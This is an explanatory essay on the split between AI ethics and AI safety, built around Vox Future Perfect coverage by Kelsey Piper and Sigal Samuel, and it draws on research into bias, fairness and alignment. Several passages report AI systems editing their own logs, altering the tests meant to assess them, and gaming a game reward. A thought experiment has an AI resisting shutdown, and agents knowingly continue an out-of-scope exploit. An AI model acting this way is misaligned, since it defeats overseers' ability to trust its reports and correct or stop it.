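# Vox's Future Perfect writers on the divide between AI ethics and AI safety

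## The writers, the articles and the two research fields

AI ethics and AI alignment are two fields of research on what can go wrong with artificial intelligence. Researchers in AI ethics study the moral problems of AI in use, such as bias, privacy, the treatment of workers and who is responsible for a system's mistakes. Researchers in AI alignment try to work out how to get AI systems, especially very capable ones, to pursue what people actually want. In August 2022 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at the American news site Vox, wrote that the people working on these problems had split into two hostile factions. Her colleague Sigal Samuel had written about bias in AI that April, and wrote about AI's dangers in 2023 and 2025. A Vox podcast series, *Good Robot*, covered the divide in 2025.

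The ethics camp is most concerned with AI's present harms. The safety camp, which Piper calls the alignment camp, is most concerned with alignment and the loss of human control. Many of its members fear existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or permanently end humanity's control over its own future.

### What the two fields study

Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, described AI ethics as work on "the moral concerns raised by AI systems". She wrote that most of this work deals with data privacy and with AI bias, a system's unfair treatment of a group. In her example, a system denies a woman the credit card limit it would give a man with identical qualifications. This can happen without anyone intending it, because such a system learns from records of past decisions. If lenders used to give women less credit, the system will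 repeat that pattern.

She defined alignment in terms of the risk that, as AI systems become more powerful, the methods people use to train and oversee them will become less and less useful for getting them to do what people want. In the worst case, humanity would hand its future to systems whose goals it does not understand and can no longer influence.

The stock illustration is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment that Julia Longoria, the host of *Good Robot*, retells in the series' first episode. The episode also ran as The TED AI Show's *The magic intelligence in the sky* (2025). In the story, engineers instruct a superintelligent AI to make paperclips. It learns to make them out of anything, resists every attempt to switch it off because that would stop production, and eventually turns the galaxy into paperclips. The AI understands that humans care about children and art, but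 it pursues the goal its makers gave it. The story is deliberately absurd, and people who find it persuasive use it to illustrate how humans could lose control of AI, without claiming that paperclips will be the cause.

Milder cases are no longer hypothetical. Piper (2026) reported in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that current systems have edited their own logs to conceal what they did, and have taken over the computers they run on to change the tests meant to assess them. Sometimes no human had asked them to do anything of the sort.

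Piper's two definitions describe different kinds of problem. The woman with the low credit limit exists now and could in principle complain. The alignment problem, as Piper put it in 2022, is a trend whose worst consequences lie ahead. Yet she also observed that ethicists and alignment researchers often worked on similar problems. Both fields had teams in universities and at the major AI companies, though fewer companies had alignment teams.

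### Future Perfect and its money

Piper and Samuel wrote their articles for Future Perfect, a section that Vox opened on 15 October 2018. It took its outlook from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. According to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018), the senior correspondent Dylan Matthews and the policy editor Elbert Ventura led the section, and the Rockefeller Foundation gave $380,000 over 14 months to launch it.

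The idea came out of a long-running argument between Matthews and Ezra Klein, one of Vox's founders. On the section's first anniversary, Matthews recalled that they had argued about what they would write if their only instruction was to cover the most important things in the world, particularly those that few others covered. Piper said in a 2019 talk to effective altruists, published as *Future Perfect*, that Klein had once answered that they would never write about anything but malaria. She said that she, Matthews and Klein were all effective altruists and that the section looked at the world through an effective altruist lens, but she insisted that it was not an effective altruist project. If GiveWell, the charity evaluator to which the section sent its readers, turned out to be buying yachts, she said, Future Perfect would report it in detail.

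This closeness matters because effective altruism is tied to one side of the dispute over AI. The movement began with global poverty and later became fascinated by AI, as Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) recounts, and it strongly influenced the founders of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. So Future Perfect, a section with effective altruist premises, was reporting on a dispute in which many effective altruists had already taken a position.

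At first, Future Perfect did not take money from effective altruists, or at least not from the obvious sources. Piper said that the Rockefeller Foundation, which declined to renew its grant, was not particularly effective altruist. She added that the section would probably refuse direct funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism or Open Philanthropy, two central institutions of the movement, because such money might make readers, and eventually the writers themselves, doubt that the writers were free to say what they thought. The EA Forum's reference page *Future Perfect*, which cites Vox's own funding notice, lists later donors including James McClave in 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators in 2020 and 2021, and the BEMC Foundation from 2021 to 2023.

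The clearest case came in August 2022, the month of Piper's article on the two factions, when the family foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried awarded Future Perfect $200,000. Bankman-Fried was a cryptocurrency billionaire and one of effective altruism's best-known supporters. The money was for a reporting project planned for 2023 on what Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant it Got* describes as bottlenecks in technology and innovation, a subject that had little to do with AI ethics. His company FTX collapsed that autumn, and American prosecutors charged him with fraud. Defector's *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed* quotes an article about the collapse in which Matthews disclosed the grant and wrote that, under its terms, Future Perfect owned its work and kept its editorial independence. A Vox spokesperson later told Defector that the section had spent $14,000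 before the news broke, had put the project on hold, and planned to give the rest to a restitution fund if one was created. Defector harshly criticized the arrangement but rejected the charge that Bankman-Fried had bought anyone's coverage.

A second tie is to the AI company Anthropic. In March 2026 Vox told readers that the BEMC Foundation still funded part of Future Perfect and that the foundation's major funder had been an early investor in Anthropic. Vox said that neither had any editorial input. The same article disclosed that Vox Media, its parent company, has a partnership agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Longoria also mentioned that partnership in the first episode of *Good Robot* and said she was not sure what it meant. In its ethics guidelines, Vox (2026) promises to disclose a current grant or investment relationship with any company it covers. Vox disclosed the Anthropic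 link even though it is less direct, passing through a foundation and one of its donors.

None of this is evidence that a donor shaped an article. According to Piper, the grants freed the section's writers from the page-view targets that many Vox departments had to meet. She said in 2019 that without the money, the section would probably have run *more* pieces on AI and plant-based meat, because those drew readers and articles on global health did not. Bias in the writers themselves is harder to rule out than donor influence, and the two writers' histories matter more here than the grants.

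### Piper and Samuel

Piper encountered the safety camp's ideas long before she became a journalist. In about 2010, when she was 15, she was reading Harry Potter fan fiction and found *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his version, kind, nerdy relatives raise Harry and teach him science, and he sets out to fix everything wrong with the world. Yudkowsky wrote it partly to draw readers to his blog, Less Wrong, and Piper became one of them. The people in the community that formed around his writings call themselves rationalists and try to correct the errors built into human thinking. Much of the early worry about existential risk from AI developed in that community.

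As a teenager in the 1990s, Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligent AI that would end poverty and death. At around 20 he concluded that the attempt would almost certainly go badly, and he has warned against it ever since. Piper told Longoria that she found all this "cool and exciting and interesting" and tried to persuade her friends that it was. She later moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where she lived with several people whose posts she had read in high school.

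Kelsey Piper studied symbolic systems at Stanford University and founded the student effective altruism group there, according to the EA Forum page *Kelsey Piper*. She then led the writing team at Triplebyte, a recruiting company, and joined Vox in September 2018. By August 2022 she had published more than 300 articles there. In an early interview, *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things*, Wiblin and Harris (2019) listed her subjects as factory farming, existential risks and ways to improve science and voting. She told them she had joined Future Perfect "for EA reasons", because it seemed one of the best ways she had of improving the world.

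Her 2018 article "The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity" belongs to that effort. Piper told Wiblin and Harris that she hoped to change which worries count as respectable, though she did not expect 2,000 words to change anyone's understanding of a complicated idea. When a young person tells family and friends about deciding to work on AI risk, they might say they have heard of the problem and are glad someone is working on it, or they might think of a weird Silicon Valley "apocalypse cult". She thought newspapers and magazines could influence which reaction they have. Her aim was an advocate's as well as a reporter's, which makes her an unusually well-informed observer of the dispute but also one who has a stake in it.

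Piper still had doubts about publicity. In her 2019 talk, she described two stories the public might come to believe about AI. In the simple one, technology companies are about to do something stupid and the government should regulate them first. In the second, anyone who builds powerful AI, whether a company, a government or a charity, will run into technical problems so hard that even rules that look cautious may not prevent a bad outcome. She feared that coverage like hers would spread the simple story when people would need the second.

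Samuel earned a philosophy degree at McGill University, published a novel, *The Mystics of Mile End*, and edited the religion section of the *Atlantic* before joining Future Perfect in early 2019. WPR's *Sigal Samuel*, a biographical note from her years as a staff writer, lists her subjects as AI, neuroscience, ethics and the intersection of technology and religion. She came to AI through questions about values and belief, and her articles on the divide keep returning to them.

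By August 2022 the section had grown to nine people, including Piper and Samuel. Samuel is still at Vox. Interfaith America's *Sigal Samuel* lists her as a senior reporter there, and she writes a column answering readers' questions. Piper left in 2025 for The Argument, a liberal magazine that launched that August, where she is a staff writer covering AI, technology, science and politics.

In her September 2026 article there, Piper reported that the leading AI companies intend to have AI do most of the work of developing better AI. OpenAI has announced that it is making progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. There are too few people to watch that many systems, so humans would depend on reports that the systems themselves write. She believes that most of the public doesn't know about this plan and would try to stop it if they did. In her subheading, she calls for regulating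 the people who are "spending billions to build a machine god". She has moved far since her 2019 talk. That year she worried about readers who would stop at regulation. Her reason for wanting it now comes from the harder story, since she doubts that even the companies' own experts will be able to follow what their systems do.

### Timnit Gebru's exit from Google

The ethics camp also has a formative episode, which took place at Google. Timnit Gebru co-led the company's ethical AI team, had co-founded the nonprofit Black in AI and was well known for research that exposed discrimination by AI systems. In 2020 she and several colleagues, including the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the systems trained on enormous amounts of text that underlie today's chatbots. These models were already central to Google's business.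 On 2 December, after a long disagreement over the paper, Google forced her out, according to MIT Technology Review, which interviewed her twelve days later.

According to Gebru, a Google vice-president told her in late November to retract the paper. She spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply to the objections she could gather, and asked for a conversation. In response, Google asked her to confirm that she had either withdrawn the paper or taken the authors' names off it. Google's head of research, Jeff Dean, said in an email that the work had gaps and left out relevant literature. Gebru pointed to its 128 citations and to the drafts that the authors had sent out for comment, including to people who build such models and people likely to disagree. Google declined to comment on the interview, so this account of the dispute is largely hers. By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees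 and 4,300 other people had signed a petition that called her dismissal "unprecedented research censorship".

The affair widened the argument from what AI systems do to who may study them. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that it showed AI research needed far more independence, with sources of money other than corporations and the American military's research agency. She said it also showed that technology companies needed outside oversight, because they would not regulate themselves. She did not want ethics researchers to leave the companies altogether, but she argued that without legal protection for whistleblowers they risked serving as a "fig leaf". She also faulted universities, because in her view the same racism and sexism start there and people carry them into industry.

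Gebru said that meaningful AI ethics work can question the fundamental premises of AI, and that the people most affected by a technology should have a large say from the very beginning. This is much broader than privacy and bias, which Piper's definition emphasizes. A fairer credit-scoring system would address the problem in Piper's example, but it wouldn't answer Gebru's question of who decided to build the system and whether the people it scores had any part in that decision. To Gebru, the simple story that had worried Piper in 2019, in which companies behave badly and somebody has to restrain them, was a fair description of what had just happened.

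### The works in order

- April 2022: Samuel, in Vox, on why it is so hard to make AI fair.
- 10 August 2022: Piper, in Vox, on the two factions and what divides them.
- March 2023: Samuel, in Vox, on the case for slowing AI down.
- March 2025: *Good Robot*, Longoria's four-part podcast for the Vox show *Unexplainable*, made with Future Perfect, on the people who are trying to shape AI and what they fear from it.
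- September 2025: Samuel, in Vox, on the worldviews behind rival predictions about AI.
- 8 September 2026: Piper, in The Argument, on the AI companies' plan to hand their own research over to AI.

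## What each side said the other was neglecting

In her 2022 article, Piper wrote that the ethics camp thinks the safety camp ignores real problems that people already face and obsesses over future ones that may never come. Many in the safety camp, she wrote, think that much of the "ethics" work at the big AI labs is public relations that lets companies look concerned and avoid embarrassment without changing AI's overall course.

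The ethics camp objects to the safety camp's choice of problems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the "distraction argument". Talent, money and attention are limited, the argument goes, so devoting them to unlikely catastrophes leaves less for the people AI already harms, who have to wait for justice until someone has dealt with the speculative danger. The safety camp could answer this objection by working on more of today's problems.

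The public relations charge concerns whether an ethics team has any effect on its company. Someone who makes it may accept that biased AI hurts people and approve of every topic the team has chosen, but still believe that the company ignores the team. The charge applies only to ethicists employed by AI companies, and not, for example, to a university researcher who studies credit scoring. Roytburg and Miller describe a broader complaint, the "scoping argument", which also applies to university researchers. It holds that calls for justice or inclusivity may be right but are too vague for an engineer to build into a model.

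### Piper's evidence

Piper supported the distraction charge by quoting Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had earlier run policy at OpenAI. Clark belongs to the safety camp, but he wrote that some people who work on policy for advanced future AI tend to ignore or play down the harms of AI already in use. His admission is stronger evidence than another accusation from the ethics camp would have been. But it concerns only some of the safety camp's policy people, so it can't support a claim about all its researchers.

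On the public relations charge, Piper cited Meredith Whittaker, who had worked on AI ethics at Google and joked about needing the PR department's approval. Whittaker only partly concedes the charge. She agrees that public relations has too much power over ethics work, but she was mocking the company. Timnit Gebru made the same complaint seriously when she described how a Google vice-president told her to retract a paper.

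Piper paraphrases each accusation instead of quoting anyone who makes it, then turns to a member of the accused camp who partly agrees. That is a generous way to report a feud, but it leaves out the accusers' reasons. Readers don't learn why an ethicist might think the feared future will never arrive, or which ethics teams the safety researchers have in mind. The lack of an ethicist making the accusation is the more serious gap, because Piper had been close to the safety camp since her teens.

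She also cited survey evidence that most AI ethics experts do not expect the top companies to change how they develop AI and put moral and social concerns first. The most likely source is a canvass that the Pew Research Center and Elon University published in June 2021, *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm Within the Next Decade*. Of the 602 people who answered, 68% said that most AI systems in use by 2030 would not follow ethical principles focused primarily on the public good, and 32% said they would.

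If this is the survey Piper meant, it supports her claim less than her sentence suggests. Pew did not draw a random sample, and the respondents included developers, business leaders and activists as well as researchers, so the label "AI ethics experts" is too narrow. The question covered AI systems in all kinds of organizations, while Piper wrote about the top companies. Above all, a gloomy forecast is not evidence that ethics work is public relations. Gebru, who does not trust companies to regulate themselves, would probably have answered no as well.

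Piper added that many safety researchers level the public relations charge at one another. She noted that plenty of people make AI more powerful and justify it as a way to learn how to make it safe. On the most pessimistic view, nearly everyone in both fields is helping to build stronger AI with better publicity. Critics of the safety camp call a related practice "safetywashing", a term Roytburg and Miller mention in connection with researchers who treat a good benchmark score as a substitute for meeting a moral standard. Piper's point makes the charge much weaker as a complaint about ethicists, since it applies to anyone whose employer sells the thing they are supposed to restrain, and Clark's company, Anthropic, sells AI.

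### The ethics camp's own version

*Good Robot* presents the distraction charge in the ethicists' own words. The first episode, as The TED AI Show ran it, ends with a preview of the second, which turns to the ethicists. One speaker in the preview doesn't mind the AI apocalypse as a thought experiment, but objects when such thinking "sucks up all of the money and the resources". Another worries that AI could kill people, and thinks about how it could "kill us slowly". A third calls the talk of superintelligence "word salad".

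Piper's phrase about problems that may never come covers both of these objections, but they lead to different conclusions. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a meaningless idea would spend nothing on preparing for it, while someone worried about money could accept the research if its budget were modest.

A talk published by the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge University (MCTD, 2023) is among the more dismissive. The speaker describes AI as "computational statistics on steroids" and concludes that there is no robot takeover to fear, only "imaginary problems in an imaginary future". The speaker would start instead from Ruha Benjamin's idea, in *Race After Technology*, that automated systems discriminate by default. That idea gives researchers something to look for in any new system. The argument against a takeover is weaker, because knowing that a system runs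 on statistics does not tell anyone how much it will be able to do.

The most detailed case comes from Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*. They were replying to a May 2023 statement in which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All four are AI researchers, and one is a vice president at Google. They are imperfect representatives of the ethics camp, since they also complain that many ethicists dismiss progress in AI altogether, but they give the reasons missing from Piper's article.

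Richards and colleagues write that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by changing the environment. They argue that AI is doing none of these to humans. It depends on people for electricity, chips and data centers, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep them alive. Before it could do without them, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories. Richards and colleagues call such steps checkpoints because people could see the danger growing and intervene. Until then, they think, surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and AI's effects on workers deserve the attention.

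They then respond to the argument that extinction would be so bad that even a small chance of it should come first. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is rational because damnation would be infinitely bad. If a risk's importance is its probability multiplied by its harm, and the harm is infinite, then any probability above zero makes the risk outrank everything else. They point out that nobody sets priorities that way, since governments spend little on stopping large asteroids even though one could end humanity.

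The point about limited attention is a good answer to people who think the chance of catastrophe is tiny, but much of the safety camp doesn't think it is. At the rationalist conference where Julia Longoria recorded part of *Good Robot*, one person put the probability of doom at over 50% and another at 80 or 90%, according to the broadcast on The TED AI Show. At those odds, the case for worrying doesn't depend on infinite stakes. The estimates may be wildly wrong, but then the dispute is about how likely the catastrophe is, which the point about limited attention can't settle.

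Richards and colleagues also claim that putting existential risk first may hamper work on known harms, but that putting known harms first does not hamper work on existential risk. Their examples come from regulation. A law against releasing AI models openly, meant to stop a rogue system from spreading, could make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. If researchers had to fill in questionnaires about existential risk, they might spend less effort on checking whether their models amplify social bias. These examples are plausible but hypothetical, and the essay has no figures showing that money or attention has moved from known harms to existential risk.

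The claim that the reverse is not true is hard to reconcile with their premise that attention is finite, since an hour spent on biased hiring software is also an hour not spent studying rogue AI. They could reply that work on today's manipulation and weapons also blocks the routes to extinction, which is the point of the checkpoints. That depends on people noticing each checkpoint as it arrives, which will be harder if the companies hand their research over to AI, as Piper warned in 2026.

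Their recommendation is milder than the essay's title. They want research on existential risk to continue, and they expect some of it, such as work on detecting manipulation that no engineer intended, to be useful soon. But they object to ranking the risk of extinction by AI among the world's top priorities.

### What the two fields publish

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,550 papers to find out where the two fields' subjects overlap, which bears on whether either field ignores the other's problems. For ethics, they took the 1,770 papers from the two largest AI ethics conferences since both began in 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to it, so they gathered 1,780 papers from an earlier review, 35 labs and other organizations, and individual researchers. One of the two researchers then read every title and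 abstract in random order and assigned each paper up to three risks from lists of 60 ethics risks and 56 safety risks.

The ethics papers most often deal with discrimination, exclusion and toxic output, above all bias in automated decisions. The safety papers most often deal with badly specified systems: poor modeling choices, models that fit their training data too closely, and misleading benchmarks. These faults occur in AI that already exists, so "future problems" does not describe the largest category of published safety research.

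But the same comparison supports a charge of neglect against both sides. Almost none of the safety papers deal with people who cannot appeal against an automated decision, companies that collect data without consent, software that manages workers or AI's unequal environmental harms. Ethics papers almost never deal with AI systems that improve themselves, collude with one another or misreport their own reasoning. The safety camp could therefore have accused the ethics camp of neglect too, but in Piper's account it complained about public relations instead.

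Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven kinds of risk that both fields study, among them poor benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and AI systems whose workings nobody can explain. The two fields often ask different questions about these risks, and an answer to one question may be useless for the other. For example, when an AI system makes a decision nobody can explain, an ethicist tends to ask whether the person it affects can understand it and do something about it, while a safety researcher wants to know what happened inside the model so that people can monitor and control it.

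Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how similar the two sets of papers were each year, by turning each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The fields have grown closer, mostly because safety papers changed, but the similarity scores don't reveal the cause. Safety researchers may have taken up some of the ethicists' concerns, as critics who call safety a distraction want them to. Authors in both fields may also sound more alike because they now write with the help of chatbots, a possibility that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh raise themselves.

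Researchers in the two camps still mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics, and mapped who had written with whom among the 4,564 authors with at least two such papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations joined people from the same camp, whereas random mixing would give about half for two groups of roughly this size. Only 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within a camp rose to 90.7%.

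The 83.1% probably makes the split look cleaner than it is. Roytburg and Miller also give a figure for each camp, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, and the three percentages are exactly consistent with a calculation that uses only two groups. But their classification has a third group, the 51% of authors in the network whose papers contain both safety and ethics keywords. The calculation must have left these people out or assigned each of them to a side. A single keyword from the other field's list can be enough to count an author as mixed, but half the regular authors have still at least touched on the other camp's subjects.

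The study also doesn't compare ethics and safety with other pairs of specialties. Researchers on computer vision and on machine translation may write together just as rarely, without being considered divided. The study leaves out papers that had not appeared at a conference, so it misses part of the safety camp, which publishes much of its newest work as preprints and blog posts.

Neither study tests the public relations charge. Testing it would require following an ethics team's recommendations through a company to see which ones changed a product, and the companies control the records needed to do that.

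### The limits that Piper saw in 2022

The distraction charge also depends on how far off the safety camp's risks are. In 2022 Piper said AI could not yet do the damage that camp feared because systems had a poor model of the world and were not connected to the levers of power. She expected both limits to weaken because people were working hard to remove them.

Progress on long tasks bears on the first limit. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that an AI model can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it put the best public models at up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on a new and harder set of tasks, up from about an hour in March 2025. A system can hardly do work that takes a skilled person three days without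 keeping track of how a lot of things depend on one another, though most of these tasks involve software, and finishing a long programming job is not the same as understanding the world.

As for the levers of power, the American military has used AI to choose targets in the war on Iran that began in February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes how Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

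Maven reportedly used Claude, the model made by Clark's company, Anthropic. According to The Next Web (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

If the officials are right about Minab, the failure was one that ethicists study. People trusted a system too much, and nobody has yet been held accountable for the result. There is no sign of what the safety camp fears most, an AI pursuing a goal of its own, so the strike does not show that the camp was right about what would go wrong. But AI now has a part in decisions about whom to kill, and Piper had considered its distance from such decisions a safeguard.

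This makes it harder to call the safety camp's risks merely future ones. Human extinction is still a forecast, but neither of Piper's limits is now very reassuring, and AI systems have already edited their own logs to hide what they did. An ethicist who still calls these risks a distraction has to rely on the argument by Richards and colleagues that people will see the worst coming in time to stop it. METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, which shortens the time between one checkpoint and the next.

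## Whether biased AI and uncontrolled AI are the same problem

Piper and Samuel both suggested that the two camps are working on the same problem at different scales. Piper wrote in 2022 that alignment is in some ways the problem of AI bias "writ (terrifyingly) large", because people are giving more and more decisions to systems they don't fully understand and can't always audit. Samuel wrote in *The case for slowing down AI*, in March 2023, that many of AI's present risks are in a sense the alignment problem "writ small".

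Neither of them set the argument out formally, but it has three steps:

1. A biased system and an uncontrolled one go wrong in the same way. Each does what its makers trained it to do, which differs from what they want.
2. The same remedies help with both: understanding how models work, auditing them and taking more time.
3. So a person who worries only about bias already has a reason to slow AI down.

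The idea is older than either article. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compared an AI system to someone working under a contract. A contract for a hundred pounds of peas may not mention what happens if the peas are rotten, and nobody can write one that covers everything. AI designers have the same trouble specifying what they care about. When OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, the system circled the targets that earned points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought such gaps were routine and counted bias among them. An employer may want to choose applicants on ability and not gender, but has to find a way to build that into an algorithm.

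### Amazon's hiring tool

Samuel gave the example of an Amazon hiring algorithm. It picked up on words linked to women, she wrote, such as the name of a women's college, and ended up rejecting female applicants. The algorithm found people like those Amazon had usually preferred, as its programmers had built it to do, but Amazon presumably wanted the best people regardless of gender.

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), the Reuters report that broke the story, supports most of this. From 2014, a team at Amazon built 500 models, each for a particular job and place, to help rate applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. They penalized the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and favored verbs that male engineers tended to use, such as "executed" and "captured".

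Samuel overstates the result, though. The tool marked women down, but Dastin does not report that it rejected anyone. His sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

Amazon's tool is a good example of the shared cause. In Dastin's account, nobody asked for a preference for men, but the models learned one from the records and applied it.

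Amazon's hiring tool is a weaker example of the shared remedies. Amazon noticed the bias by 2015 and made the models neutral toward the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said this didn't guarantee that the models wouldn't find other ways to discriminate. The models recognized some 50,000 terms, so many others could indicate an applicant's sex. More time didn't save the project either. The models also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and by early 2017 Amazon's executives had lost hope and disbanded the team.

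Research into what happens inside models, which many in the safety camp regard as essential, has given researchers a better tool against bias than a list of forbidden words. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models on résumés that differed only in their signs of race or gender. In simple tests, models told not to discriminate treated the candidates almost alike. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favored Black and female candidates, with gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. Mentioning a historically Black college on an anonymous résumé could also bias the models, much as mentions of women's colleges had at Amazon. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they gave neutral-sounding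 justifications that revealed none of this bias.

Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias by changing how the models represented the candidates. A model turns text into long lists of numbers, and the average list for text about Black people differs from the average for text about White people in a particular direction. They shifted each new list to the midpoint along that direction and did the same for gender, which removed most of the difference between the groups from the lists. The gaps fell below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%, while the models kept most of their general ability.

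So the camps can share tools. But Karvonen and Marks knew what they were looking for and had examples of it. A researcher who fears that a powerful model has learned an unintended goal starts without such examples.

### Disagreement about what AI should do

The argument also assumes that people know what they want from a system and that the system fails to do it. Samuel had given reasons to doubt this a year earlier, in April 2022. *Why it's so damn hard to make AI fair and unbiased* asks readers to imagine designing an image search engine in a world where 90% of CEOs are men.

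Statisticians call a program biased if it is consistently wrong in one direction, like a weather app that always overestimates the chance of rain. If nine in ten CEOs are men, a statistically unbiased image search for "CEO" shows nine men for every woman. In everyday speech, bias means prejudice against a group, and those results might reinforce the stereotypes that keep women out of top jobs. An engineer could make the search show equal numbers of men and women, but then the results would be statistically biased. When two groups differ on average, no design avoids both kinds of bias.

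Samuel then described a bank that lends to most people with a credit score above 600 and refuses most people below it. The bank satisfies procedural fairness, which requires it to judge everyone by the same relevant facts and the same rule. But suppose members of one racial group reach 600 much less often, partly because of past injustices such as redlining, the practice of denying mortgages to people in Black neighborhoods. Then the bank fails at distributive fairness, which depends on who ends up with the loans. The bank could lower the cutoff to 500 for that group only. That would make the outcomes more equal, but two applicants who both scored 550 would get different answers because of their race.

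Timnit Gebru told Samuel that separate cutoffs could be reasonable as a form of reparations, though she wanted many policy experts to have a say. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, also supported them but pointed out that the bank would have to collect data on race, a legally protected characteristic. Other people reject reparations altogether. One computer scientist has counted at least 21 meanings of fairness. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, an article in Communications of the ACM, discusses proofs that some of them cannot hold at the same time, however well a system is engineered.

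The loan software correctly applies the cutoff the bank chose, but people disagree about that cutoff. Karvonen and Marks's method can't settle the disagreement, and it favors one side because hiding race from a model pushes the model toward one rule for everybody. A bank that wanted two cutoffs would have to let its software use race.

The same disagreement affects how people read the latest evidence on hiring. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models, giving each about 24,000 pairs of invented applicants who were identical except for names that Americans associate with Black or White people. The only model from 2023 favored White names by 2.12 percentage points, more than the 1.6 points an earlier experiment found at large American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favored White names, and nine favored Black names, by up to 3 points.

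Gao and colleagues consider bias in either direction unfair, and suggest that companies' alignment training may have caused the reversal. If so, the reversal is an alignment failure for anyone who wanted equal treatment, but someone who wanted to compensate for past discrimination might call it a success.

Other harms can occur even when the system works as intended. In a 2019 Vox article, *Some AI just shouldn't exist*, Samuel wrote that attempts to fix biased AI can hurt Black, gay and transgender people. Popular Science's *How this programmer and poet thinks we should tackle racially biased AI* gives the example of a flawless facial recognition system, which could still help a state spy on its citizens. Such a system does what its makers want, so aligning it better with their wishes would make things worse for the people it watches.

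Alignment researchers also have to decide whose wishes count. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, asks "aligned to what?" and treats removing bias as a narrower case of the same problem. When researchers tried to remove stereotypes from a program's word associations, for example, they cut the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They had to judge which links were prejudice and which were part of a word's meaning.

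For alignment the choices are much broader. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) notes that an AI system could, for example, follow people's goals, their interests, the preferences they express or the ones their behavior reveals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought some misalignment with some people's values was inevitable. One proposal is to give AI principles chosen through a fair process, and Stoyanovich similarly wants the public to help decide what counts as fair. Großmann finds the fair-process proposal more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but notes that people would then have to define a fair process.

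So bias and alignment share a difficulty that understanding the models won't remove, but it matters less in extreme cases. People who can't agree on whether a cutoff should be 600 or 500 would all object to being turned into paperclips. Preventing that would require control over the system but very little agreement about values.

### Bounded and unbounded problems

In August 2022, a reader replying to Piper on the effective altruists' online forum argued that bias is a bounded problem, because existential catastrophe is outside its scope, while alignment is unbounded, because a powerful AI system could take nearly any action. The reader concluded that the two fields have little in common and that neither can be expected to solve the other's problems, but still wanted the people in them to get along.

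This is one person's post, and the writer admitted to little confidence in the reasoning. But the researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua made a similar distinction in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020). They considered "strategic" misalignment unsafe but "agnostic" misalignment safe, even when it ends in catastrophe. They argued that without this distinction, every technology would count as unsafe. They also offered a proof that most machine learning algorithms then in use did not have the strategic problem.

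Amazon's tool could only recommend people. It had no knowledge of what Amazon really wanted and could not stop executives from shutting it down. By contrast, the agents in a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, recognized that nobody had intended the attack and carried on anyway, according to Großmann. One agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. METR investigated the incident and classed it as misalignment. Clearer instructions might not have helped, since the agents already had the relevant information about what people wanted.

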